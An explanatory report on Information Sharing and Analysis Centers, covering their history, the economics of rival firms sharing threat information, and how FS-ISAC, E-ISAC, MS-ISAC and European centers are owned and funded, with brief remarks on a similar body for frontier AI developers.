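# Information Sharing and Analysis Centers: how rival firms share through a trusted body, and what one for advanced AI would need

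## What an ISAC is and how the model spread

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, is a body through which the firms of one industry, many of them competitors, warn each other about threats. Members report what they have seen, mostly signs of attacks on their computers. The center's staff analyzes the reports and passes the results to the other members. Most ISACs are non-profits. Firms join by choice, and the center cannot force them to report. The first opened in the United States in 1999 for banks and other financial companies.

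That center, the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC), is still the best known, and a case from 2014 shows how it works. In August of that year, news broke that hackers had got into the American bank JPMorgan Chase. They had taken information on 76 million households and 7 million small businesses. According to Insurance Journal's *JPMorgan Hackers May Have Hit Multiple Financial Firms* (2014), FS-ISAC circulated JPMorgan's data on the attack so that other financial companies could check whether the same people had attacked them. The data included the internet addresses of the servers the hackers had used to reach the bank's computers and carry information out. Other companies searched their logs for those addresses. Some found that their servers had been connecting to them, and others found traces in the firewalls that had kept the intruders out. By early October, investigators had linked the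 hackers' computers to possible attacks on at least 13 more companies, though some of the connections might have been ordinary traffic.

### What goes in and what comes out

An address of this kind is a threat indicator, a technical sign of an attack that others can search for. Other common indicators are file names and file signatures. A firm can use an indicator to check whether an attacker has already been inside its network, or to block the attacker beforehand. Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, drew on 16 interviews with security practitioners and experts to map how American firms share such material. They found that the organisations they studied mostly exchange indicators, although firms could also share accounts of whole incidents, weaknesses in their systems, defensive measures and good practice. Indicators are probably the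 easiest of these to share, because an address reveals something about the attacker but very little about the victim, whereas a description of an unrepaired weakness could help the next attacker or embarrass the firm.

The services members receive vary by center. In *Testimony of Bill Nelson*, Nelson (2018), speaking as FS-ISAC's chief executive, described its services to a Senate committee. It sent out alerts from members and other trusted sources by email, telephone, web portal and automated feed, and held regular conference calls. More than 3,000 people had joined its latest emergency call. It also ran exercises in which banks and government departments rehearsed their response to an attack, and smaller groups for people with the same job or from the same kind of institution. Members could submit reports anonymously. Johnson (2014), in *Testimony of Doug Johnson*, called the center a trusted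 third party because it passes on warnings without naming the firms that supplied them, a rule known as non-attribution.

FS-ISAC's members include banks, credit unions, stock exchanges, insurers and payment processors, and their fees pay for much of its work. Other centers are owned and funded differently, but most also serve the organisations that run a particular sector. According to the State of Wyoming, most can issue warnings at any hour.

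### From one national center to many

The idea grew out of a worry about "critical infrastructure", which the Clinton Administration (1998) defined as the physical and computer systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government", such as telecommunications, energy, banking, transport, water and emergency services. Private companies own and run most of these systems in the United States, so the evidence of an attack that threatened national security could be in the logs of a bank or a power company.

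In July 1996 President Clinton set up a commission to study the problem, chaired by Robert Marsh, a retired Air Force general. A few weeks after the commission finished its report in October 1997, Marsh (1997), in *Statement of Robert T. Marsh*, told a House subcommittee that information sharing was the most immediate need. Owners had told the commission "time and again" that they wanted to know more about computer threats. They had also said they needed a setting where they could talk freely, to each other and to the government, without bringing on regulation, losing the public's confidence or damaging their reputations. Marsh also listed legal obstacles, including antitrust and liability. Much of the later history of ISACs consists of attempts to deal with these fears.

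The commission proposed two layers. In each sector, an association acceptable to the owners would act as a clearing house, collecting and protecting information from the companies. Above the sectors, government and industry staff would work together in a single Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where they would receive reports from every source, work out what was happening across the country's infrastructure and send their conclusions back to government and industry.

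Clinton responded with Presidential Decision Directive 63 on 22 May 1998. It kept the single center but made it a private body, which companies would design in consultation with the government. The government's own analysts and investigators went into a separate National Infrastructure Protection Center at the FBI, which would exchange information with the private center. The Clinton Administration suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, as a model. A center of that kind would have technical expertise but no regulatory or police role. Besides relaying warnings, it would do work closer to research, compiling baseline statistics on the various infrastructures and keeping a library of historical data. Companies did not have to take part, but officials were to "strongly encourage" them to do so.

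The national center never appeared. Individual sectors set up their own centers instead, according to *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The finance sector set up the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999. In early 2000 an existing body, the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications, took on the role for its industry, according to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications. Nineteen technology companies announced a center for information technology in January 2001, the fourth to form, according to Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001). Eight more formed within two years of the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the same period, FS-ISAC began to cover physical threats as well as digital ones.

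The president had asked for one center, but ISACs formed by sector. Sedenberg and Dempsey infer an assumption that companies share threat information most effectively with others in their own industry. The assumption is plausible, since banks run similar systems and attract similar thieves. The drawback is that when an attacker moves from banks to retailers, reports of the attacks go to a different center.

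### How many there are

The centers dealt with that problem by forming a council in 2003, now called the National Council of ISACs. It holds routine calls, runs joint exercises and coordinates in emergencies, according to the National Council of ISACs (2026). The council is also the best, though imperfect, source for the number of ISACs. In December 2017 it had 24 members, of which it counted 21 as ISACs. Four years later it described itself as a body of 27 ISACs, and in 2026 it gives its size as 28 organisations.

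These figures are for the council's membership, so they only approximate the number of ISACs. The National Council of ISACs' *Member ISACs* lists both a non-profit that keeps medical supplies moving after disasters and an information-technology forum inside the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. A center can also run for years before it joins. The newest member, which serves American school districts, dates from 2020 and joined in July 2026.

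The centers differ far more in size than in kind. Johnson reported that FS-ISAC had grown from under 100 members to over 4,700 by March 2014, and Nelson reported about 7,000 members in 44 countries by May 2018. Small institutions accounted for most of the later growth, with over 4,500 community banks, credit unions and similar institutions joining between 2014 and 2018. Kizzee (2026) reported in *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* that the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments, passed 5,000 members in the first half of 2026 under a paid membership model introduced in 2025. The ISAC for universities and research bodies has just over 620 member institutions.

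Lessons from ISACs this large may not carry over to artificial intelligence, because there are only a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leaving a firm's name off a report hides its source fairly well among 7,000 firms, but may not hide it at all among six.

### The wider category, and Europe

Some groups of organisations face a common threat but don't make up a sector, such as law firms or the businesses of a single region. American law has a broader term for bodies that serve such groups, the Information Sharing and Analysis Organization, or ISAO. The term comes from the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, but few people outside government had reason to use it until February 2015. That month, the Obama Administration's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) told the Secretary of Homeland Security to encourage the formation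 of ISAOs on the basis of sector, region "or any other affinity", including a response to a particular new threat. Members may be public or private, and an ISAO may seek a profit. The order also provided for an outside body to write voluntary standards for ISAOs on matters such as contracts, operating procedures and privacy.

An ISAC is thus an ISAO that serves a sector. Sedenberg and Dempsey found newer ISAOs for legal services and sports, and others for Maryland and Southern California. The founders of an ISAO don't first have to persuade the government that they represent an industry, or that the industry is critical infrastructure, so companies that build AI models could form one now.

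Europe adopted the model later and more loosely. The fullest survey is *Information Sharing and Analysis Centres (ISACs)*, published in 2017 by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, after interviews and consultations covering 17 member states. The first European ISACs served finance and energy. Of the later ones, some cover a single country, some cover a single sector, and some work across borders. Industry leads most of them and looks to governments more for a secretariat and expertise than for money. ENISA counted informal groups as well as formal organisations, and assumed that public bodies would be members alongside companies. A European "ISAC" may therefore be a regular meeting of people who trust each other, while FS-ISAC has a staff of more than a hundred, so European and American counts are not comparable.

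### What an ISAC is not

An ISAC is most easily confused with regulators, trade associations and commercial vendors of threat intelligence, which also collect information from competing firms.

A regulator can demand information and punish a firm for what it finds. The law also requires firms to send it formal incident reports after defined events such as a breach. Sharing through an ISAC is voluntary and continuous, and information flows in several directions. The JPMorgan case suggests that companies may treat a peer and an official differently. While FS-ISAC was circulating the bank's data, American officials wrote to dozens of financial companies and asked them to report warning signs. Citigroup, HSBC and the payroll company ADP had found some signs but had not answered the letters, according to an anonymous source cited in Insurance Journal. Their lawyers may have been slow, and the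 letters were only requests, because the FBI had no authority to compel a reply. Still, the officials' list of companies that had found signs did not match the industry's.

A trade association exists to advance its industry's interests, above all with the government. The financial sector formally separates that work from the exchange of warnings. It has a separate coordinating council, which Johnson called the sector's "policy arm", while FS-ISAC was the "operational arm". But their leadership overlapped. Johnson was vice chairman of the council and a director of FS-ISAC, and he worked for the American Bankers Association. Other industries make little attempt to separate the two. The Real Estate Roundtable, a lobbying group, manages the ISAC for commercial property. According to the National Council of ISACs, the Maritime ISAC's mission includes representing maritime interests before government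 bodies. Combining the roles may do little harm when a center shares lists of hostile addresses, because an address is hostile no matter who circulates it. It would matter more if the center published judgements about how dangerous its members' own products were.

Commercial vendors sell much the same information that an ISAC circulates. They gather it from their own research, from sharing groups and from sensors on their customers' networks. Sedenberg and Dempsey point out that customers have no say in how a vendor does this and can only decide whether to buy and later whether to renew. An ISAC's members supply information as well as receive it, and in many centers they choose who runs the center. That gives them some control over what happens to a report after they submit it, which a vendor's customer can get only by contract.

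Vendors can also pool what they know. Several antivirus companies formed the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014, required every participant to contribute daily, and turned it into a non-profit in 2017. Facebook itself ran ThreatExchange, through which large internet companies such as Pinterest, Twitter and Tumblr shared indicators. Those companies were giving their reports to a company that competed with them for users and advertising. An ISAC that is independent of its members avoids this problem because it can act as a neutral third party, an organisation that holds and analyses rivals' data and competes with none of them.

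## Deciding whether competitors have reason to share

A firm that joins an ISAC usually receives the other members' warnings whether or not it sends any of its own. The harder decision comes after joining, each time the firm discovers an attack and must choose whether to report it. Anyone setting up a center needs some idea of what members will choose. Economists have used game theory to study this question since the early 2000s, and the two founding papers reach nearly opposite conclusions.

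### What a firm gains and what it risks

A warning mostly benefits the firm that receives it, which can block the attacker or copy a defence that worked elsewhere. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, suggest that a firm known to share may win the trust of customers and partners, but mostly the sender has to hope that other firms will share in return.

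The firm that shares information bears the costs. Its staff have to write the report, and if news of a breach gets out, customers may leave and the share price may fall, as stock market studies found for some breaches. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) cites a 2002 survey in which IT executives worried more about losing consumers' confidence than about the direct financial damage.

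The stock-market studies looked at publicly known breaches. A report to an ISAC is confidential, so the sender suffers this loss only if the report leaks. Confidential reports do leak. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, a federally funded center that collects reports of security flaws, and accused it of passing the company's findings to potential competitors. Around the same time, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. Firms also worried that a report might become public under the Freedom of Information Act, or that they might face liability for information they had shared in good faith. Infrastructure owners had raised similar concerns with Marsh's commission in the 1990s.

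Good confidentiality rules can reduce all of these drawbacks, but they do much less about the help a useful warning gives a competitor. Naghizadeh and Liu point out that a firm may prefer not to share a way of stopping an attack, because the attack may then hit a competitor whose customers will switch. The firm has this incentive even if its report would be anonymous.

### Two models with opposite results

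*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. More spending makes a breach less likely, and each firm tries to minimise the sum of its spending and its expected losses. If one firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information protects the receiver as much as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 on its own, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends $6.67, receives information worth $3.33, and is as safe as before for a third less money.

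In the general version, security can go up or down, because a firm may cut its spending by more than the help it receives makes up for. In one numerical example, a firm's spending falls from 1.70 to 1.56 and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it adds to its expected losses. A government that supports an ISAC to make infrastructure safer might be less satisfied with that result.

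These results assume that somebody makes the firms share. When Gordon and colleagues let each firm choose how much to share, sharing collapsed. Leaks and rivalry had nothing to do with it, because sharing costs nothing in the model and the authors deliberately left out any profit from a competitor's breach. The trouble is that firm B, on learning more from firm A, cuts its own security budget and so has less to pass back. A therefore does better by sharing less, and B is in the same position. Gordon and colleagues concluded that the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither firm would want to change alone, is for both to share nothing. (Strictly, a firm that receives nothing is indifferent, since sharing is free. But no arrangement in which both firms share is stable.)

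This is free riding, taking what others share while contributing little or nothing. It affects budgets too, because even when sharing is compulsory, each firm ignores the protection its spending gives the other, and the pair would be better off if either spent a little more. Gordon and colleagues analysed a remedy in which the center charges each member for the other members' losses, minus a fixed rebate, so that every firm cares about its partners' breaches as much as its own. To set the rebate, the center would have to know how spending affects each member's risk and how much each member stands to lose, and it is hard to imagine a real ISAC knowing either.

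Gal-Or and Ghose also modelled two firms, but included customers. The firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices for competing products. The crucial assumption is that customers have more confidence in a firm, and buy more from it, when its competitor shares security information with it. But a firm that shares more also risks losing more of its own customers through leaks.

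In the model, a firm shares information even though this wins customers for its competitor, because a competitor with strong demand raises its prices, which lets the first firm raise its own. Since sharing softens price competition in this way, it complements security investment, and when one firm does more of either, the other does more of both. Firms share more when customers can easily switch between their products, because price competition would otherwise be fiercer. Larger firms also share more. These results depend on sharing increasing demand, and if it put customers off, neither firm would share anything.

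Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference between the two papers to this demand effect, which the earlier model lacks. They also found that their own result is easy to reverse. In an extension, shared information lowers the competitor's cost on each sale, which gives it a reason to cut prices. If that effect is strong enough, free riding returns, and a firm shares less when its competitor shares more.

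Which model fits an industry depends largely on whether customers know that a firm shares information and buy more from it as a result. That is plausible for Gal-Or and Ghose's main example, security vendors that belong to the information-technology ISAC and sell to corporations such as Lockheed Martin and Citibank. It is much less plausible for retail banks, because few people choosing an account have heard of FS-ISAC. For most industries the free-riding model is probably the safer starting point, and it would be unwise to count on fierce competition to increase sharing.

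Neither paper tested its model on data. Gordon and colleagues could cite only a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Many of those companies may not have belonged to an ISAC. *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (Laube and Böhme, 2017) reviewed the theoretical work and found that many papers simply assume sharing is beneficial and that empirical tests were still often missing.

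### A worked example

Both models treat sharing as a decision that firms make once. ISAC members deal with each other for years, which changes the answer.

Suppose two rivals each discover one attack a month. A warning raises the recipient's payoff by b = 1.0 and lowers the sender's by c = 0.4, counting staff time, the risk of a leak and the help to a competitor. A firm's monthly payoff is then as follows.

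| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm shares** | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| **Firm withholds** | 1.0 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm is 0.4 better off if it withholds. Both firms therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would get 0.6 if both shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and biologists use the same payoffs in their most basic model of reciprocity, the subject of *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*.

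Now suppose the game repeats every month, and a firm stops sharing for good with a rival that withholds. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on next month's payoff relative to this month's. A firm has a low δ if it is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end. A firm that always shares earns 0.6 + 0.6δ + 0.6δ² + …, which equals 0.6/(1 − δ). A firm that withholds earns 1.0 this month and nothing afterwards. A firm does at least as well by sharing if 0.6/(1 − δ) is at least 1.0, which requires a δ of at least 0.4. In general, the threshold is c/b. Most firms that expect to be in business next month should have a δ well above 0.4.

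If the competitive cost raises c to 1.2, however, no δ is high enough to make sharing worthwhile. Two firms that share every month each lose 0.2 a month, no matter how patient they are, even if their customers would benefit from the exchange.

Adding members can help because, in one version of Naghizadeh and Liu's model, each firm gains from every other firm that shares but bears the burden of disclosure only once. With three firms and c still at 1.2, each member gains 2.0 and loses 1.2, so sharing is worthwhile again and the threshold is 0.6. That works if the burden is mostly staff time or the risk of a leak, but the harm from helping competitors grows with the number of competitors who read the report. To improve the balance, a center would need members from outside the firm's own market. Even then, the gains from adding members shrink as the group grows, because more of the warnings overlap.

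### When rivals share

Rivals have most reason to share when the same attackers target all of them. If only half the warnings concern an attacker who will ever reach the receiver, b falls to 0.5 and the threshold doubles to 0.8. JPMorgan's list of addresses was valuable to its peers because the same hackers may have attacked them too. Sharing it probably also did JPMorgan little further harm, because the breach was already in the news.

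Rivals must also expect to keep dealing with each other. Exclusion is not much of a threat to a firm that is about to leave the market or expects to get so far ahead that it will no longer need anyone's warnings.

Exclusion also works only if members notice who is holding back, and a firm that hides a breach looks much like one that has not had a breach. If a rival notices a withheld warning with probability p, the threshold becomes c/(c + p(b − c)). With c back at 0.4 and p at one in ten, it rises from 0.4 to 0.87. Naghizadeh and Liu proved that sufficiently patient firms can still sustain nearly full sharing if an outside monitor, such as a government agency or a research group, judges each member's contributions and publishes its verdicts. This can also work without a monitor if members tell each other whom they suspect. The verdicts can be imperfect, but some honest firms will look guilty,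 so permanent exclusion is probably too harsh in practice. A center can count what each member sends while keeping senders' names from other members.

The cost c depends heavily on what the information is about. A hostile internet address reveals nothing about a bank's prices or plans, but firms may have reason to misreport or withhold their production costs. Gordon and colleagues describe earlier work which found that trade association members have reason to understate their costs so that competitors leave them more of the market. *Supply Chain Information Sharing among Competitors* (2026) models rivals deciding whether to join a platform for supply-chain information. In this model, firms with high costs may be reluctant to join because competitors can exploit what they reveal, though such a firm may join anyway once several competitors have, to avoid being left uninformed.

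The antivirus companies in the Cyber Threat Alliance share threat information even though it is a large part of what they sell. Perhaps they do so because the alliance requires daily contributions, which makes free riding easy to spot.

### Evidence from the laboratory and from practitioners

Laboratory experiments support the basic logic. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, which in the example means when δ is above c/b. But in early experiments, subjects often failed to cooperate even when it could be an equilibrium. Doubt about the other player may be one reason. In the example, a firm that thinks there is a 50% chance its rival will never share needs a δ of at least 0.57, because half the time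 its first warning will get nothing in return. A founder would therefore want δ to be well above the threshold, and ideally some first members who already trust each other.

The most direct evidence on practitioners comes from Switzerland. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) reports a late 2017 survey of the national ISAC, answered by 262 of its 424 members, all senior managers responsible for their organisations' cybersecurity. Swiss law did not oblige them to share. On average, they rated the usefulness of sharing at 4.1 out of 5, but their agreement with statements that they frequently shared their own knowledge averaged only 2.7.

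Members who expected others to help them in return shared more often and responded more to other people's reports. Members who found sharing slow or laborious did less of both. These findings fit the example well, since the expected help is the payoff from later rounds and the effort is part of c. They also suggest a center could get more reports by making them quicker to file. Few members expected a bonus, a higher salary or more job security for sharing, but those who did shared more often.

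Hopes of a better personal reputation among the members made no measurable difference. This might mean visible contributions matter less than the theory implies, but the evidence is weak because the questions were about earning praise and status, while the theory is about losing access after being caught free riding.

Mermoud and colleagues surveyed members only once and relied on their own reports, so they could not show that expecting help causes people to share. People who share a lot may have learned that they get help. The survey is least informative about rivalry. The members came from government, banking, energy, health care and telecommunications, so many of them did not compete with each other. Mermoud and colleagues asked members whether their colleagues would take advantage of shared knowledge, but dropped the question from the analysis because the answers were inconsistent with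 those to the other questions about trust.

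## Choosing the owner, the funding and the role of government

Before sending its first report, a firm will want to know who runs the center, who pays for it and whether officials can read the firm's reports. American ISACs differ widely on all three. Banks and other financial firms own and pay for FS-ISAC. The electricity industry's center, the E-ISAC, is part of the organization that fines power companies for breaking security rules. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, relied on federal money for two decades and lost it in 2025.

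| | FS-ISAC | E-ISAC | MS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Board** | 17 directors, 16 of them from member firms | Trustees of NERC, which enforces the grid's standards | Board of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit |
| **Money** | Mostly fees; revenue of $50.9 million in 2024 | Compulsory charge on the power industry | Federal money until 2025; now fees and a subsidy from the non-profit |
| **Who hires the staff** | The center, whose board picks the chief executive | NERC | The Center for Internet Security |
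| **Government's seat** | None | None on the board, but a federal regulator approves the budget | None for the former federal sponsor, though every member is a public body |

### A center that its members own

FS-ISAC's members elect its board. In November 2026, FS-ISAC's *Board of Directors* listed the chief executive and 16 people from member firms, including JPMorganChase, Citi, Wells Fargo and the insurer AXA. Nearly all the firms represented on the board are large, although most members are small banks and credit unions. The directors serve without pay.

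According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*, 97.9% of the center's 2024 revenue came from its services and none from donations or grants. Fees depend on a firm's industry and size, so a few large banks may supply a good part of the money, but no outside sponsor can cut it off. Despite this income, the center spent more than it took in every year from 2018 to 2021, and at the end of 2020 it owed about $1.2 million more than it owned. Revenue then rose from $32.0 million in 2021 to $45.4 million in 2022, and the deficits stopped.

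FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* bar regulators from the channels through which members share, although an agency's staff can join if they need the warnings to protect the agency's own systems. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum for central banks and regulators. It also posts two liaisons to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and two to CISA's British counterpart. The liaisons bring government reports back to the members. FS-ISAC passes a member's report to government only if that member agrees, and leaves out the member's name.

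Personal acquaintance probably mattered as much as these rules. Sedenberg and Dempsey suggest that FS-ISAC managed to include law enforcement by slowly bringing in officials its members already knew. They also point to a limit of member ownership, which evidently does not make thousands of firms equally willing to confide in one another. In 2016, eight of the largest American banks reportedly formed their own group for sharing and cooperation, one of about two dozen subgroups in or around FS-ISAC.

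### A center inside the enforcer

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit that writes reliability and security standards for the power grid and can fine companies that break them. It works under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government regulator. NERC also runs the E-ISAC, whose head is a senior NERC officer. Utility executives advise the center through a Member Executive Committee, but NERC's trustees make the decisions.

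Suppose a utility discovers that hackers got in because it had not installed a security update that NERC's standards required. A warning would help other utilities, but it would also reveal the violation to NERC, which can fine the utility. NERC therefore bars E-ISAC staff from telling its enforcement staff about possible violations they come across in their work. Enforcement staff have to find violations by other means, such as audits and companies' own admissions.

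The wall separates two groups of staff who work for the same chief executive and trustees, so a utility has to trust NERC to follow a rule that restricts NERC itself. Some reports to the center are also mandatory, because one of NERC's standards, CIP-008, requires utilities to notify it of certain cyber incidents. In January 2020 FERC ordered NERC to supply more information about the E-ISAC and to change the NERC rules that cover it. NERC's reply included a section on coordination between the E-ISAC and the work on reliability standards. What utilities report may therefore influence future standards, even if it cannot lead to a fine for an old mistake. It is hard to know whether utilities hold back information for these reasons.

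In return, the E-ISAC gets steady funding. NERC charges the industry an assessment based on electricity use, which consumers ultimately pay. NERC's trustees approved the 2026 budget, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities. FERC accepted it on 30 October 2025, according to WECC, one of six regional bodies that work with NERC. A utility cannot avoid the charge by ignoring the center, but it can still benefit from other utilities' reports without sharing its own.

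The utilities that pay have much less control over spending than FS-ISAC's members do. In July 2026 the American Public Power Association (2026) and two allied groups objected to NERC's plan to raise assessments by 10.3% a year from 2027 to 2029. The total, which covers all of NERC's work, would reach $153 million, up from $78 million in 2022. The groups asked NERC to check whether its growing spending on threat intelligence duplicated that of federal agencies, and to keep the annual increase slightly below 10%. They asked for such a small reduction perhaps because they knew their members would have to pay whatever NERC and FERC decided.

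### A center that the federal government paid for

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, runs the MS-ISAC and consults an Executive Committee on matters such as prices. Federal support began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). This support let states, cities, school districts and police departments join for free and gave them a security operations center they could call at any hour.

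The federal government funded the MS-ISAC, but many local bodies did not want to share with the government. In *Bolstered info-sharing seen as a key to ransomware policy* (Mitchell, 2021), John Gilligan, the head of CIS, said that "many entities are not quite on board with sharing with the feds". Officials had promised not to use shared reports for regulation, but some potential sharers still did not trust them. Gilligan thought they did trust ISACs, and he wanted Washington to fund other ISACs as well. The MS-ISAC was thus a buffer between local governments and its sponsor. This arrangement can work well as long as the sponsor is content to pay for a body that stands between it and the data.

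Federal funding for the MS-ISAC ended in two steps, according to the Center for Internet Security (CIS)'s *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. On 6 March 2025 the federal government cancelled ten categories of work, including threat analysis, the distribution of warnings and incident response. It continued to fund network sensors, the blocking of malicious websites and security advisories until its agreement with CIS ended on 30 September. The first step therefore cut funding for analyzing and circulating threat information, which is most of what makes a center an ISAC. CIS paid for that work itself in the meantime and began selling memberships on 23 June, priced according to each member's budget.

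Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reported that the March cut was $10 million. In early September, 30 cybersecurity professionals, including a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, asked Congress to fund the center, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*, but the agreement still ended. In *CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments*, the agency presented the change as a new model of offering grants, free tools and expertise to state and local governments. Towns could still get federal help, but it would come from the kind of agency that some public bodies had been reluctant to share information with.

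### What happened to the members

When its federal funding ended, the MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026, the date of the latest published count, it had 5,618, about 70% fewer, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Only 21 states and two territories remained. In 2026 the center celebrated reaching 5,000 members under the paid model that replaced free membership.

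Just over half of the remaining members, 2,895, belonged because their state had bought a membership for all its local governments. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) counted eleven such states in February, and by June there were fifteen. The center had therefore replaced one large sponsor with fifteen smaller ones, which is safer, but it can still lose many members if one state withdraws. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local bodies lost access.

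Price was one of several reasons to leave. Kentucky reviewed its own cybersecurity programs and decided that membership was not worth the money. Many cities and counties could not afford the fees, and some states had already passed their budgets when the fees arrived. The membership figures do not separate governments that could not pay from those that saw too little value in membership, a distinction that matters to anyone deciding whether to subsidise a center.

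Sharing has also probably fallen less than membership. Joining used to be free, so the old total included organisations that hardly used the center. In mid-2026 CIS was still removing thousands of localities that had neither paid nor cancelled, starting with those that used few services. The center was collecting data from roughly 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. Gilligan told Cybersecurity Dive that the quality of its threat information had not suffered. Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* concedes that staff cuts hurt the center's analysis at first, but says that automation has made up for them. CIS was selling memberships when it gave these assurances, and it is too early to tell whether they will hold.

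The center was still running in the second half of 2026, but the June count came before the hardest tests of the new model. Statewide memberships began on 1 October 2025 and lasted a year, so those states had to decide in autumn 2026 whether to pay again. Organisations that joined on their own before September 2025 got 18 months for the price of 12, and their first renewals fall between late December 2026 and February 2027. CIS had promised to keep federally funded computer protection free for the members who used it, but only until 30 September 2026.

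CIS also spent about $1 million a month supporting the MS-ISAC in 2025. By mid-2026 it still provided some subsidy, and Gilligan would not say how long that would continue. Senator Mark Warner had drafted a bill to make the government resume funding.

This history shows how quickly a single sponsor can leave. It is weaker evidence that charging fees from the start would have been better, because a center that charged small towns would probably never have reached 18,574 members. Federal money made that broad membership possible, and the towns with the smallest budgets had the most to lose when it ended. Among the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, only 254 received free or discounted membership from CIS.

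### How European centers divide the work

ENISA's survey grouped Europe's ISACs by whom they serve. Many were much less formal than these three. A country-focused ISAC brings together security teams from many sectors, usually informally. Portugal's had 31 teams from government, banks, energy companies and elsewhere. Lithuania's members were individual experts, who kept their membership when they changed jobs.

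Industry bodies ran some sector ISACs, and governments helped run others. In Poland, the bank association ran one for 23 banks, which made up 83% of the commercial banking sector. In the Netherlands, the national cybersecurity center served as secretariat for several sectors, while companies organised the meetings. ENISA found this kind of government help more typical of small countries, where officials have fewer companies to bring together. It also reported that trust was harder to build in international ISACs, which cover a sector across borders, because attitudes to sharing differ between countries.

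ENISA also distinguished three kinds of governance. A structured ISAC has a chair or a board, with terms of reference. A supported one relies on a permanent secretariat, often a public body, to set the agenda and keep meetings regular. A flexible one has no fixed roles, and volunteers take turns hosting. Flexible governance costs almost nothing, but ENISA warned that members may lose interest. A structured ISAC can still be a small organisation. The European energy ISAC elected a board, and its chair had to come from a utility, but it had no office or staff and hired an outside organisation to do its bookkeeping.

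When ENISA asked how these centers were funded, mandatory fees made up 33% of the answers, voluntary contributions 28% and government subsidies 17%. The remaining 22% were mostly members giving their own time, rooms or catering. These percentages are consistent with 18 answers in total, so mandatory fees would lead voluntary contributions by only one answer. Some of the experts ENISA consulted believed that paying a fee made members share more. It may, or the members keenest to share may also be the most willing to pay.

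ENISA described government funding mainly as a way to start an ISAC, with members taking over the cost once the sector was ready. The European energy ISAC grew out of an EU-funded project. The MS-ISAC also switched to member funding, but after twenty years of free membership, it had less than seven months to do so.

### What a government connection is worth

The best reason to involve a government is that it can do things companies cannot. One practitioner told Sedenberg and Dempsey that nothing removed attackers as well as "putting them in jail for their crimes". Intelligence agencies also know about attacks that no company has detected. A center can benefit from this without giving officials a seat, since FS-ISAC gets government reports through its liaisons.

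Classified warnings are harder to obtain because recipients need vetted staff, secure networks and secure buildings. When Sedenberg and Dempsey did their study, one federal program passed classified threat data to only four companies, AT&T, CenturyLink, Verizon and Leidos, which used it to protect their customers. Sedenberg and Dempsey judged that the government information shared more widely with companies was often out of date or of no practical use. A founder should therefore find out what an agency can deliver before offering it influence over the center.

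Some firms will share less if government is involved. Several of Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviewees said that Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance had made firms reluctant to share with any federal agency, whatever the formal rules were. But ENISA found national cybersecurity agencies in almost every European ISAC. Sector regulators seldom belonged, because companies might not discuss their weaknesses in front of someone who can punish them. Police and intelligence services usually attended particular sessions as guests. This division is sensible, and it suggests deciding which officials to include based on their powers, rather than including or excluding government as a whole.

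There is no agreed formula for the role of government. The ISAO Standards Organization, which Obama's order provided for, debated the subject for years. In *Enabling Private-Public Partnerships for Cyber Information Sharing* (2020), its working group called this one of the hardest subjects to reach consensus on and did not claim to have complete answers.

### Who can dismiss, defund and demand

A founder can compare the options by asking who could harm the center, starting with who can dismiss the director. At FS-ISAC, that power belongs to the board and so ultimately to the members. In September 2026 John Denning, the center's security chief, took over from Valerie Abend as interim chief executive. The announcement by FS-ISAC (2026) gave no reason for the change. In it, the chair, who is also head of information security at TD Bank, thanked Abend on the board's behalf. Member control keeps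 a director attentive to members' needs, but it could also make a director slow to publish something that embarrasses a large member. A fixed term, or a rule that dismissal takes more than a simple majority, would give the director some protection. Putting the center inside another organisation, such as NERC or CIS, would not remove the problem, because the director would then depend on that organisation.

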